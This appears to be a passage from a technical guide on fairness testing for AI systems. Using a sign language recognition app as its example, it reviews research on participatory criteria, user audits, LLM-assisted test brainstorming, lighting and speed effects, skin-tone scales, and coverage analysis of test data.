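In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people with no training in AI to decide how to judge the fairness of a model that rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks. In individual sessions of about 95 minutes, the researchers explained the model and the standard fairness measures, then helped participants turn their own ideas into criteria that a computer could check.

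The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard measure to a group the participant chose. Only two of those concerned age or gender, and the other 13 concerned characteristics that the law does not usually protect. One participant, for example, wanted to know whether the model treated unskilled workers with good credit as well as it treated people in other jobs. Another used a familiar factor, age, but wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, the group usually protected in tests of credit models.

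These results show that affected people can improve the factors and levels on a list. They are weaker evidence that such people can find a missing factor, because participants worked from the 20 features in an existing dataset. Luo and colleagues recruited the participants, whose average age was 31, through a university's postings and social media. Most tried to imagine the biases that others might face, while five drew on disadvantages of their own.

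For the sign language app, a workshop could begin with a question about daily life, such as where people last signed and what they were holding at the time. Answers might include signing with one hand while cooking, from the passenger seat of a car, or under a street light. The team should hold the sessions in sign language and pay those who attend. It should also recruit from more than one place, since members of a single Deaf club may come from the same region, school or age group.

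### Audits by users and bias bounties

Once a working version of the product exists, users can try it on their own inputs and report what goes wrong, which is called a user-led audit. A bias bounty adds prizes for the most important findings. In 2021, Twitter held one for the program that cropped pictures on its site. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that had been made slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned, and another showed that it favoured English text over Arabic.

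Signers could do the same with a trial version of the app. A left-handed user would soon notice if it kept misreading her, even if nobody on the team had thought about handedness. Such an audit finds actual failures, while people in a workshop can only suggest where they might be.

An audit does not show how common the failures are. Ten reports from left-handed users could mean that the app fails for most of them, or that one person kept trying until it had failed ten times. People looking for failures try again when the app works and report when it does not, so the team cannot calculate an error rate from their reports. The team should add left-handedness to the plan and test it properly. An audit also reaches only people who have a suitable phone, hear about the trial and have time to take part.

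### Asking a language model

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Testers' Biases* that recruiting and motivating people for audits is hard. Their tool, Weaver, uses a language model to give a single tester a wider range of ideas.

The tester first enters a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". Weaver then prompts the language model with questions about it, such as what types there are, where it happens and what motivates it. The questions are based on 25 general relations in ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge. Weaver repeats the process on the answers to produce two layers of related concepts, and the tester can request more at any point.

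This produces too many suggestions to read, so Weaver first shows about ten. It tries to choose a set with the highest value of

total difference between the chosen concepts + α × total relevance of the chosen concepts

where α is a positive number that sets how much relevance counts. To measure difference, Weaver converts each concept into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how far apart the lists are. To measure relevance, it uses a small language model to estimate how natural it sounds to say that the concept often occurs in the context of the seed.

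Checking every possible set would take too long, so Weaver gives each concept a total, made up of its relevance and its differences from all the others, and removes the concept with the lowest total. It repeats this until ten remain. The table shows one step for the sign language app, using invented figures and α set to 1.

| Suggestion | Relevance | Difference from the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
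| Dim room | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Evening | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Gloves | 0.7 | 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Left-handed | 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.4 | 3.0 |

Weaver would remove "evening", though it is the second most relevant suggestion, because it is so similar to "dim room". It would keep "left-handed", though the least relevant, because it is unlike the rest.

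#### How much Weaver found

Yang and colleagues compared Weaver's suggestions with lists that people had made for four tasks. The list for detecting pedestrians came from existing documents, and the list for detecting hateful memes came from an earlier user study. For the other two tasks, judging a text's attitude to feminism and to climate change, the researchers combined the ideas of 20 people who had worked without Weaver's suggestions. Recall is the share of the listed concepts that Weaver also produced. Precision is the share of Weaver's suggested links between concepts that made sense, based on a sample of 50 links for each task.

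| Task | Concepts on the list | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful memes | 101 | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| Pedestrians | 146 | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Attitudes to feminism | 145 | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Attitudes to climate change | 185 | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Average | 144 | 90.6% | 80.5% |

For pedestrians, Weaver missed about 12 of the 146 concepts, and about a quarter of the links it suggested were wrong. The wrong links matter little, because a tester can delete one in seconds. The high recall is encouraging, but it only means that Weaver found most of what people had already thought of. Missing a group did not lower the score if neither the people nor the language model had come up with it.

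Weaver mainly missed two kinds of concepts. Some were very specific, such as "old photo", where Weaver had only "photo". Others combined two concepts. For climate change, it had "fossil fuel uses" and "developing countries" but not the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. This second weakness matters a great deal for a test plan, because a tool that suggests "older signers" and "dim light" separately has not suggested testing older signers in dim light. The team has to form the combinations itself and then count how many the data contain, as a later section explains.

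#### Whether it helped people test

In an experiment, the same 20 people, all graduate students, each tested ChatGPT on the two attitude tasks, once with Weaver's suggestions and once without. They spent 25 minutes writing test cases and another five listing concepts that deserved further testing. With Weaver they identified 57.6% more concepts. These were also more varied, covering 47.7% more of the clusters into which Yang and colleagues had grouped similar ideas. Part of the increase may be because picking an idea from a screen is quicker than thinking of one.

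Participants found about 11 failing test cases in each session, with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect that in a longer session, people without the tool would run out of ideas while the others continued to find failures. This is plausible, since people without it increasingly returned to subjects they had already covered, but the experiment was too short to show this.

Weaver also drew attention away from some subjects. When testing attitudes to feminism, people who used it looked more at violence and rarely at careers in science and technology, which people without it often considered. Testers can guard against this by writing down their own ideas before they look at the tool's.

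A specific seed can produce more useful suggestions than a broad one. A developer whose software explains computer code got generic suggestions from a broad seed, but much more useful ones after asking about the specific difficulties beginners have with code for drawing charts. For the sign language app, "things that make signing hard for a phone camera to read" would probably work better than "sign language".

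#### Newer models

Weaver used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Recall on the climate task fell from 91% to 83% with Llama 2, a smaller open model, so model quality makes some difference. Today's models contain far more knowledge, and a tester can ask them directly for combinations, but a better model does not automatically give a more varied list.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI is short for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the more recent GPT-4o to generate stories about possible harms. They wanted the stories to get the attention of developers who saw no ethical risk in their own products. When they used a single prompt, the stories were often generic and kept returning to race and gender.

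A system that divides the task into steps produced better results. It starts with a fixed set of harms and asks the model who might be affected, including people whom developers usually overlook. It then asks for relevant characteristics of those people, such as age, and writes a story for each pairing of a harm with an affected person. Next, it shows the model its own stories and asks for less predictable ones. Finally, it groups similar stories, samples from the smallest groups, and makes the chosen stories more concrete. One story described an office building where software delayed repairs to the accessible lift because only one employee used it.

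In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories identified five times as many new categories of harm as those who read ordinary ones. They also took ten times as long on the task, which may explain some of the difference. Nahar and colleagues measured the variety of harms people named, but did not check whether a test plan based on those harms would include more of the groups for whom a product fails. Their method is still useful for drawing up a list, because pairing every harm with every kind of person makes the model cover cases it would otherwise miss.

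Eight of the 15 software testers interviewed for *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) already used language models in a simpler way, to draft test cases, usually from a written description of what the software should do. If the description of the sign language app does not mention signing speed, the drafts may not either. The testers stressed that a person has to check the output. For the sign language app, at least one checker should be someone who signs.

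### The list for the sign language app

Suppose the team's app recognises ASL and is for adults. After using several of these sources and removing duplicates, the team settles on five factors.

| Factor | Levels | Main reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29, 30–44, 45–59, 60–69, 70–79, 80 and over | Hands may become stiffer or less steady with age |
| Skin tone | Light, medium, dark | The camera has to distinguish the hands from the face and background |
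| Lighting | Bright, indoor, dim | People sign at home and outdoors, by day and by night |
| Signing speed | Slow, conversational, fast | Volunteers sign more slowly from a word list than in conversation |
| Dominant hand | Right, left | Left-handed signers produce a mirror image of many signs |

The age bands are narrower at the top because the team expects hands to change most in old age. A single band for everyone over 60 could hide a failure among people in their eighties. Six bands require more volunteers than three, but the team can merge bands later if the results are similar. To split a band later, the team would need to have recorded exact ages.

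The team chose skin tone over race because the camera records colour, and people of the same race can have very different skin tones. The team compares each volunteer's hand with a printed colour chart in good light. Judging skin tone from the test recordings would not work, because anyone's hands look darker in a dim room.

Lighting and speed came up in the workshop, and the lighting gap in the Brazilian interviews was another reason to include lighting. The next section discusses how to define the levels of each. The team added handedness after a user complained about the trial version. About one person in ten is left-handed, and in many signs the dominant hand moves while the other stays still, so a model that has mostly seen right-handed signers may misidentify the dominant hand.

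These levels give 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 324 combinations, more than the 270 volunteers the team had earlier. Another factor with four levels would raise the number to 1,296. The team therefore left out several other candidate factors, and it should record which ones and why.

**Sex.** The police test is a good reason to consider sex, and a difference in hand size could affect the results. The team asks volunteers for their sex and will report results by it, but does not try to recruit volunteers for every combination of sex and other characteristics.

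**One-handed signing.** The dominant hand factor does not cover people who can use only one hand. The team recruits them as a separate group because they are too few to find in every age band and skin tone, and the test would probably include none of them if the team didn't seek them out.

**Regional dialect.** Dialect changes which sign a person makes, while the five chosen factors change how a given sign looks to the camera. ASL has several regional signs for "birthday", for example, and the team first has to decide which of them the app should accept. If its word list contains only one, the team may discard a correct regional sign as a volunteer's mistake. If volunteers copy each sign from a demonstration video, the recordings won't include their own regional versions.

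The team needs to recruit people who use Black ASL and ask them to help decide which signs count as correct. Many Black signers do not use it, so the team could fill every cell for dark skin and still have no recording of Black ASL.

**Age of learning to sign.** Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign later than hearing children learn to speak. People who learn late often sign differently from those who have signed since infancy. Speed captures only a little of this difference, since signers in either group can be fast or slow. The team asks each volunteer when they began to sign, to compare results for early and late learners and to help search the errors for unexpected groups.

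Dialect and Black ASL need a separate test with its own word list. Until the team runs that test, it should name the variety of ASL it tested in the app's description, because the plan can't support the broader claim that the app "works for ASL users."

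## Variation in the input: speed, lighting and image quality

The sign language team has listed three speeds and three kinds of light, but two people watching the same clip may disagree about whether it counts as "fast" or "dim", so the team needs measurements. In *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models*, Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani (2024) tried several measurements on real sign language videos and compared each with two models' errors.

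They used ASL Citizen, a collection of 83,399 videos of 52 people signing single words from a list of 2,731. The signers recorded themselves, so their pace, lighting and background vary. The collection is meant for dictionaries that people search by signing to a camera, a task close to that of the example app. The first model, called the video model here, works from the images. The pose model works only from the positions of 27 points on the signer's body and hands, which another program has to locate first.

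### Turning conditions into numbers

Some signs take longer than others, so a video's length in seconds partly depends on the word. Atwell and colleagues therefore compared each video with other videos of the same sign:

z = (length of the video − average length for that sign) ÷ standard deviation for that sign

The standard deviation measures how much the lengths vary. If recordings of the sign for "doctor" average 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 3-second recording has a z-score of +2 and a 1.5-second recording has a z-score of −1.

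For speed, they measured how far each hand moved in every quarter of a second, averaged these distances over the video, and again compared the result with other videos of the same sign. This measures average movement rather than signs per minute, so someone who sits still for two seconds and then signs quickly can get a low speed.

They measured image quality with BRISQUE, a program that rates an image without needing a clean copy for comparison. A higher score means a worse image. The score is easy to compute, but it combines blur, graininess and other faults in one number, so a tester can't tell from a bad score alone which condition to recreate. Image quality also depends on speed and lighting. In a dim room, a phone camera usually exposes each frame for longer, so a fast-moving hand leaves more blur.

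### How accuracy changed with speed

The table gives the share of signs that each model got right, by right-hand speed and by video length. "Below" means slower or shorter than average for the sign.

| Standard deviations from average | Speed: pose model | Speed: video model | Length: pose model | Length: video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 below | 23.8% | 50.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 1 to 2 below | 51.7% | 61.2% | 48.6% | 55.5% |
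| Up to 1 below | 63.5% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 64.8% |
| Up to 1 above | 61.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| 1 to 2 above | 57.4% | 61.6% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| More than 2 above | 51.1% | 56.2% | 46.7% | 38.5% |

Both models did best on videos of typical speed. The pose model lost about 40 percentage points on the slowest videos and about 12 on the fastest. A team that worried only about fast signing would have missed the larger drop. However, some of the slow videos may show ordinary signing with a long pause.

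Atwell and colleagues do not give the number of videos in each row. The results for the slowest videos, 23.75% and exactly 50%, would fit 19 and 40 correct answers out of 80. If the row has only 80 videos, one or two unusual signers could account for most of them.

How the models handle frames might explain some of the sensitivity to speed. The video model needs exactly 64 frames, so a program skips frames in long videos and pads short ones. Suppose a signer pauses for three seconds and then signs for two. At 30 frames a second, the video has 150 frames, and the program keeps 64. The sign itself shrinks from 60 frames to about 26, and a quick change of handshape may disappear. The pose model accepts at most 128 frames, or about 4.3 seconds. If the program cuts off the rest, it removes the last 0.7 seconds of the same sign.

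This is a hypothesis, because Atwell and colleagues did not vary the number of frames. The results fit it only in part, since the slowest movement hurt the pose model more but the longest videos hurt the video model more. The app's team could easily check its own model by adding still frames to the start of a clip the app gets right and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Separating the signer from the recording

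The pose model correctly identified 68.4% of men's signs and 52.0% of women's. Women's videos were also shorter. On average, they were more than 0.2 standard deviations below the mean length for the sign, while men's were more than 0.3 above it. The models did worse on shorter videos, so length could account for some of the difference in accuracy between men and women.

Video length probably does not account for most of the gap between men and women. Even if every woman's video had been slightly shorter than average and every man's slightly longer, the gap expected from the table would be only 5.6 points (64.5% − 58.9%), about a third of the actual 16.4. Even those 5.6 points may not be an effect of length, because women's videos are more common among the shorter ones. To separate the effects of length and gender, a tester would have to compare men and women whose videos are of similar length.

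Older participants recorded longer videos, especially those in their 70s. Atwell and colleagues watched the recordings and saw that older signers more often paused before or after the sign. If pauses cause the errors, trimming them automatically may help more than adding more older people to the training data. But the study could not show how the models performed on the people who recorded the longest videos, because the test set contained only 11 signers, none of them in their 40s or 70s.

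With so few signers, individual habits also matter a great deal. The pose model's accuracy ranged from 43.9% for one woman to 78.9% for one man, and another man, at 55.6%, scored below three of the six women. Some signers mouthed the word, some spelled it on their fingers first, and one repeated the sign. Thousands of videos do not make up for having so few people, as a later section explains.

Atwell and colleagues also ranked 19 features by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Image quality and hand movement came far ahead of age, gender and signing skill. This ranking may be an artefact, so the results by speed are better evidence for testing conditions as well as groups. The figure for image quality was 0.692, which is about the maximum possible for a model that is right about 52% of the time, as one version of the pose model was. Taken literally,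 this would mean that the quality score alone reveals whether the model got each sign right. Yet the rank correlation between image quality score and the video model's accuracy was only −0.037, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The mutual information figure is probably so high because almost every video has its own exact quality score, which lets the calculation match each score to a single result. It can't do this with age and gender, which have only a few values.

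Atwell and colleagues got a small improvement by retraining the pose model with low-quality videos repeated more often. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 55.8%, and the gap between men and women fell from about 18 points to 17. Both versions were less accurate than the pose model released with the dataset, which scored 59.4%, so it is unclear whether the method would improve the better model.

More recent work does not answer these questions. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) also used ASL Citizen but reported only average accuracy. It warns that a training method that gives unusual examples less weight may work less well for signers with unusual styles. *JSL-DC* (2026), a Japanese dataset, includes only Japanese signers and a narrow range of skin tones. *SignDATA* (2026) notes that How2Sign, a widely used ASL dataset, also has limited skin tone diversity.

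### Setting the levels for the app

A z-score depends on who is in the data. If all the volunteers sign carefully from a word list, someone signing at an ordinary conversational pace will count as fast. The team could instead film fluent signers in conversation and time each sign from the start of the movement to the end. This excludes pauses, which the team can record separately. For each sign, the middle 80% of times could count as "conversational", longer times as "slow" and shorter times as "fast".

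The team can measure lighting with a light meter held near the signer's hands. The average brightness of the image is a worse measure because it also depends on the signer's skin and clothes and on the camera's automatic adjustments, so a person with dark skin in a bright room could end up in the "dim" row. The team might count anything over 1,000 lux (the unit of light falling on a surface) as bright and anything under 100 as dim. It should also note whether there is a window or lamp behind the signer, since a bright background can leave the hands in shadow at any meter reading.

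### Measuring skin tone

Lighting affects how a person's skin tone appears on video. The ASL Citizen participants did not state their race or ethnicity, so Atwell and colleagues used a program to estimate skin tone from one frame of each video. Both models were more accurate on videos where the program detected lighter skin. But the program could give the same signer different tones in different videos, and by default it treated most videos as black and white. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that lighting may have affected the result.

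The program did little better than random guessing when Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) tested it on everyday photographs for *Skin Tone in the Wild*, using a ten-tone scale. It matched the human annotator's choice for 12% of the photographs and came within one tone for 28%. Random guessing would have scored 10% and 28%. The sign language result may therefore mean that the models work better in well-lit videos, whatever the signer's skin tone.

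Researchers mostly use one of two skin-tone scales. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his to classify how skin reacts to the sun, and the sociologist Ellis Monk helped design his to represent a wider range of people (*Skin Deep*, 2023).

| | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 6 | 10 |
| Basis | How skin burns and tans | Visible colour |
| Introduced | 1975 | 2022, by Google |
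| Known weakness | Represents darker skin poorly | Matches lighter skin less accurately |

The Monk scale is the better choice for testing a camera because it describes what the camera records and makes more distinctions among darker tones. However, *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) found the scale's colours inaccurate when compared with calibrated measurements of skin, particularly for lighter skin. People's ratings on every scale tested were also biased by factors unrelated to skin tone.

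Human raters often disagree too. In the dataset that Matias and colleagues built, annotators chose the same Monk tone only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one tone 88% of the time. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) found substantial disagreement on the Fitzpatrick scale even when raters had example pictures and colour-corrected images, and found automatic rating particularly difficult without an object of known colour in the picture. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), controlled experiments have shown that light and cameras can also shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale.

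Automatic methods have improved since the program used on ASL Citizen. The model that Matias and colleagues trained came within one tone for 87% of people in their own data, but for only 70% in another dataset, FACET. That may be good enough to estimate the overall mix of tones in a large dataset, but it is a weak basis for assigning individual volunteers to groups when the team can measure each person's tone.

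The sign language team compares each volunteer's hand with a printed chart in good light, which avoids many of these errors. Two people should make the comparison independently. The team should record each result on the full ten-tone Monk scale, even though the plan uses only light, medium and dark, so that it can regroup the results later, as with exact ages.

The number of levels also affects the results. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) tested three models and found that the accuracy gap between groups was 3.1 to 6.4 points larger with six skin tone groups than with three. Some of this increase may be arithmetic, because splitting groups further can widen the gap between the best and worst group or leave it unchanged, but cannot shrink it.

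### Changing one condition in the same clip

Comparing bright recordings with dim ones usually means comparing different people, rooms and phones. A tester can avoid this by taking one clip, changing a single condition, and checking whether a sign-language app still gives the same answer. The signer, sign and background stay the same, so if the answer changes, the altered condition caused it.

To find out whether a condition affects one group more, the team compares the drops in accuracy:

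extra drop = (older signers' accuracy before − after) − (younger signers' accuracy before − after)

Suppose darkening the clips lowers accuracy from 90% to 72% for older signers and from 95% to 89% for younger ones. Accuracy falls 12 points more for older signers (18 points versus 6), which is more than twice the original 5-point gap between the groups.

The team should also check the scores, since darkening a clip could leave the best guess right but lower its score from 0.85 to 0.78, below the app's operating threshold.

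*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a program that detects people, using photographs darkened to several levels. Detection got worse for every skin tone as the images darkened, and the program generally found people with lighter skin more often. Its confidence scores also seemed higher for lighter-skinned people, but this difference was no longer significant when the test used 1,000 images for each tone.

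How much such a test proves depends on how closely the alteration resembles the real condition.

| Alteration | What it reproduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Add still frames at the start | A pause before signing | The small movements of a person waiting |
| Mirror the clip | Left-handed forms of many signs | Signs whose direction has a meaning, such as "left" |
| Darken the clip | Lower brightness | Graininess, and blur from longer exposure |
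| Play it at double speed | Fewer frames for each sign | The way people change their movements when they sign fast |

The last row matters most for the app. A fluent signer in a hurry makes smaller movements, drops repetitions, and starts shaping her hand for the next sign before finishing the current one. Speeding up a clip of careful signing doesn't reproduce these changes. The clip can reveal a problem with timing if the app fails on it, but the team still has to film people signing fast if the app passes.

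#### Synthetic images

Image generators can change things that a tester cannot change in a real person. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, for example, describes generating versions of chest X-rays in which only the patient's race is meant to differ, then checking whether a diagnostic model's output changes. The sign language team could generate clips of the same signer with darker skin or in a moving car at night.

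It is hard to be sure that a generator has changed only the intended feature of a clip. A generator that darkens a hand may also blur the gap between two fingers, which can turn one sign into another, so a fluent signer has to check the results. A generator trained on few older signers may produce people who look 80 but move as if they were 30. Synthetic clips are useful for finding possible failures, which the team can then check with real recordings. They should not count towards coverage, because they don't show that the app works for real people.

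### Detecting pedestrians in the dark

Lighting can matter a lot for driver assistance systems. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detection programs on 8,311 real street images. It avoided generated images because these can look unnatural. The table gives the average share of pedestrians that the programs missed.

| | Day | Night | Increase (points) |
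|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 16.0 |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 19.3 |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 18.9 |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 21.9 |

A daytime test would have found no difference between men and women, but at night all eight programs missed more women than men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The programs also missed children more often than adults, both by day and at night, perhaps because children take up less of the image. Skin tone made no significant difference overall by day or at night. At night, the programs missed a slightly higher share of people with light skin (47.2%) than with dark skin (44.0%), which is a reason to test whether dark skin is harder to detect at night rather than assume it.

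These were different pedestrians on different streets, so something other than darkness could have contributed to the changes. Going by the published percentages, only 71 of the pedestrians at night were children. The averages also combine very different programs. At night, four general-purpose programs missed between 4% and 15% of men and women, while four designed for detecting pedestrians missed between 48% and 72%. Li and colleagues wanted to include fog and snow but had too few images of either.

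Tests with real cars can control the conditions more closely. In night tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied the road lighting and the clothes on a pedestrian dummy. More light did not always help, and a Mazda CX-5 slowed less under brighter road lighting when the dummy wore white, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). A Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips.

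The American motoring organisation AAA found a similar problem with high-visibility clothing. The cars it tested avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019 (Carrier Management, 2025). AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection* also describes tests in which the dummy wore roadside workers' high-visibility clothing. The cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time by day, but at night the clothing sometimes helped and sometimes stopped the car from detecting the dummy at all. Most pedestrians rarely wear such clothing, but roadside mechanics wear it on every night shift.

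### Datasets with labelled conditions

A team can test some conditions without filming anyone if an existing dataset has the right labels. Meta's first Casual Conversations dataset, described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), has about fifteen one-minute videos from each of 3,011 people. Its labels include age, gender, Fitzpatrick skin type and whether the light was low.

For the second version, Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) collected 26,467 videos from 5,567 people in seven countries. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* has labels for both skin tone scales, video quality, and whether the person was indoors or outdoors. Most participants were under 40 and most videos were indoors. "Dark" is a weather label, but the dataset records weather even for indoor videos, so a team using that label to find dim rooms could get clips of people in well-lit kitchens at night.

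Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), has more detailed labels. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, taken with 785 camera models. Its labels include six kinds of lighting and five camera distances. The people photographed gave consent, received payment, and reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns.

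Detailed labels can help explain a gap in accuracy between groups. Xiang and colleagues found that programs for detecting people did better on darker skin in the FHIBE dataset but on lighter skin in FACET. Anyone who used only one dataset would have reached a confident and possibly wrong conclusion. For one program, the number of visible body points, such as elbows and knees, helped explain the errors. In photographs where many of these points were visible, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. In another task, labelling the parts of a face, programs did worse on older people largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly, a problem developers can work on directly.

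None of these datasets shows people signing, so none can replace the team's own recordings. FHIBE could still help test the stage that locates the signer's hands and body, since its photographs have labelled body points and varied lighting. But these photographs are easier than many everyday images because people tend to be close to the camera and centred in the frame.

Building such a dataset is expensive. Sony spent about $308,500 collecting photographs and another $450,000 on checks, legal work and software, or about $74 for each photograph it released, not counting staff time. Even so, dividing the people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine photographs or fewer. Nine photographs spread evenly over six kinds of lighting would leave one or two for each kind.

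## Checking which combinations the test data contain

The sign language team's five factors give 324 combinations, too many to check by reading a table. Database researchers have developed a shorter check that finds the broadest groups with too few cases. Software testers have developed another, which calculates the share of all possible pairs or triples of levels that appear in the data at least once.

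### Maximal uncovered patterns

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish developed the database method in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018). A pattern sets each factor to one level or to "any". For example, a recording matches the pattern "70 or over, dim light, any speed" if the signer is at least 70 and the light is dim. The team chooses a coverage threshold, the smallest number of matching cases it will accept, and a pattern with fewer matches is uncovered.

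Changing one of a pattern's specified levels to "any" gives a parent of that pattern. The parents in the example are "70 or over" with any light and speed, and "dim light" with any age and speed. A maximal uncovered pattern has too few cases, but all its parents have enough.

Suppose the team has 212 recordings, uses only two levels for each of three factors, and sets the threshold at 10.

| Age | Lighting | Ordinary speed | Fast |
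|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | Good | 90 | 40 |
| Under 70 | Dim | 30 | 14 |
| 70 or over | Good | 25 | 7 |
| 70 or over | Dim | 6 | 0 |

Each level on its own has enough cases. The level with the fewest is "70 or over", with 25 + 7 + 6 + 0 = 38. Among the pairs, "70 or over, dim" has 6 + 0 = 6 cases and "70 or over, fast" has 7 + 0 = 7. Both are maximal uncovered patterns, because their parents have at least 38 cases each. Three of the eight full combinations also have fewer than 10 cases, but each falls within at least one of these two patterns, so the method lists two gaps instead of five.

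The list of gaps depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 40 cases, the whole older group is a gap. It includes the two earlier patterns, so they are no longer listed separately. Dim light with ordinary speed (36 cases) and dim light with fast signing (14) are also new gaps.

### Searching without counting everything

Each factor in a pattern can be set to one of its levels or to "any", so the small table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns and the app's full list has 7 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,344. A computer can count them all instantly. But Asudeh and colleagues worked with Airbnb listings that have 36 yes-or-no features, which give about 150 quadrillion patterns.

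The search arranges the patterns in a graph, with the most general at the top and each pattern linked to its parents above. Adding a condition to a pattern can never increase the number of matching cases. If "70 or over" has too few cases, so does every pattern below it. None of those lower patterns can be maximal, so the search can skip them. Likewise, if a detailed pattern has enough cases, so does every broader pattern above it.

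One of their algorithms searches the graph from the top down and another from the bottom up. Both are slow when the gaps lie in the middle, so a third, DeepDiver, follows one path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs for as long as it can find an uncovered parent. With a threshold of 40 cases, it might go from "dim" (50 cases) down to "70 or over, dim" (6), then up to "70 or over" (38). The only parent of that pattern is the whole dataset, which is covered, so the pattern is maximal. DeepDiver then drops everything above and below it from the search and starts down another path.

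Such shortcuts help with most real data, but no algorithm can always list every maximal uncovered pattern in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data). Asudeh and colleagues prove this by constructing a dataset with too many patterns to list in that time. It has *n* recordings and *n* yes-or-no features. The first recording has only the first feature, the second only the second, and so on. The threshold is *n*/2 + 1.

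A pattern that requires *n*/2 particular features to be absent excludes the *n*/2 recordings that have one of those features and matches the other *n*/2, which is one too few. Dropping any one requirement adds one more matching recording, which is enough. Every choice of *n*/2 features therefore gives a maximal uncovered pattern. With 20 features there are 184,756 such choices, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. The paper puts the total above 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is too high, but the total does grow exponentially, so just listing the patterns takes exponential time.

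Real data can also produce long lists. For 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 features and a threshold of 50, the search found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Most specified five or six features. Only one specified a single feature, and fewer than 40 specified two, so a team could start with these shorter patterns.

### Choosing what to record next

Recording four more older people signing fast in dim light would close both gaps in the small table, because each recording counts towards both. Closing the gaps separately would take seven recordings, four of older signers in dim light and three of older signers signing fast.

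When there are many gaps, finding the smallest set of extra cases that fills them is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method, which picks the combination that matches the most uncovered patterns, crosses those patterns off, and repeats until none remain. The resulting set may not be the smallest, but it is larger by at most a factor that grows slowly, with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

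The team also has to decide how detailed the coverage should be. After the four extra recordings, every pair in the small table has at least ten cases, but three of the full combinations still have only four, six and seven cases.

*Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) uses a similar greedy choice, then fills the gaps with generated images, rejecting any that look unrealistic or unlike the rest of the data. This is meant to improve training data, but generated clips in test data should not count towards coverage.

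### An experiment with criminal records

Asudeh and colleagues tried their method on 6,889 records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating software that predicts reoffending. They used sex, four age bands, four racial groups and seven kinds of marital status. With a threshold of 10, each sex, age band, racial group and marital status had enough people, but there were still 65 maximal uncovered patterns. Nineteen of them specified just two characteristics. One was widowed Hispanic people. The data contained only two, both repeat offenders, so a model could learn that every widowed Hispanic person is likely to reoffend.

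To test how a gap affects accuracy, the researchers removed all 100 Hispanic women from the data, set 20 of them aside as a test group, and trained a model on everyone else. The model was right about fewer than half of the 20. Accuracy for this group rose as the researchers put 20, 40, 60 and then 80 Hispanic women back into the training data, but the gains were smaller after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

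With 20 people in the test group, each person changes the result by five percentage points, so the exact shape of the curve means little. The researchers derived their "reoffended" label from each person's number of prior offences, which is not quite what a court wants to predict. At the threshold of 10, 100 Hispanic women would have counted as well covered. The experiment is fair evidence that leaving a group out of the training data can harm that group, but it does not show that the 65 patterns are where the model fails.

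### Images without group labels

Counting combinations requires labels, which many image collections lack. Using a program to guess each person's group is risky. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) found that on one dataset, only 8% of the people a well-known face analysis program labelled as women were women.

They pay people to look at the images instead, but try to ask as few questions as possible. A worker sees a set of images and answers one question, such as whether it includes at least one woman. If the answer is no, the set needs no more checking. If it is yes, the algorithm splits the set in half and repeats the question. It stops once it has found enough members of the group to meet the threshold.

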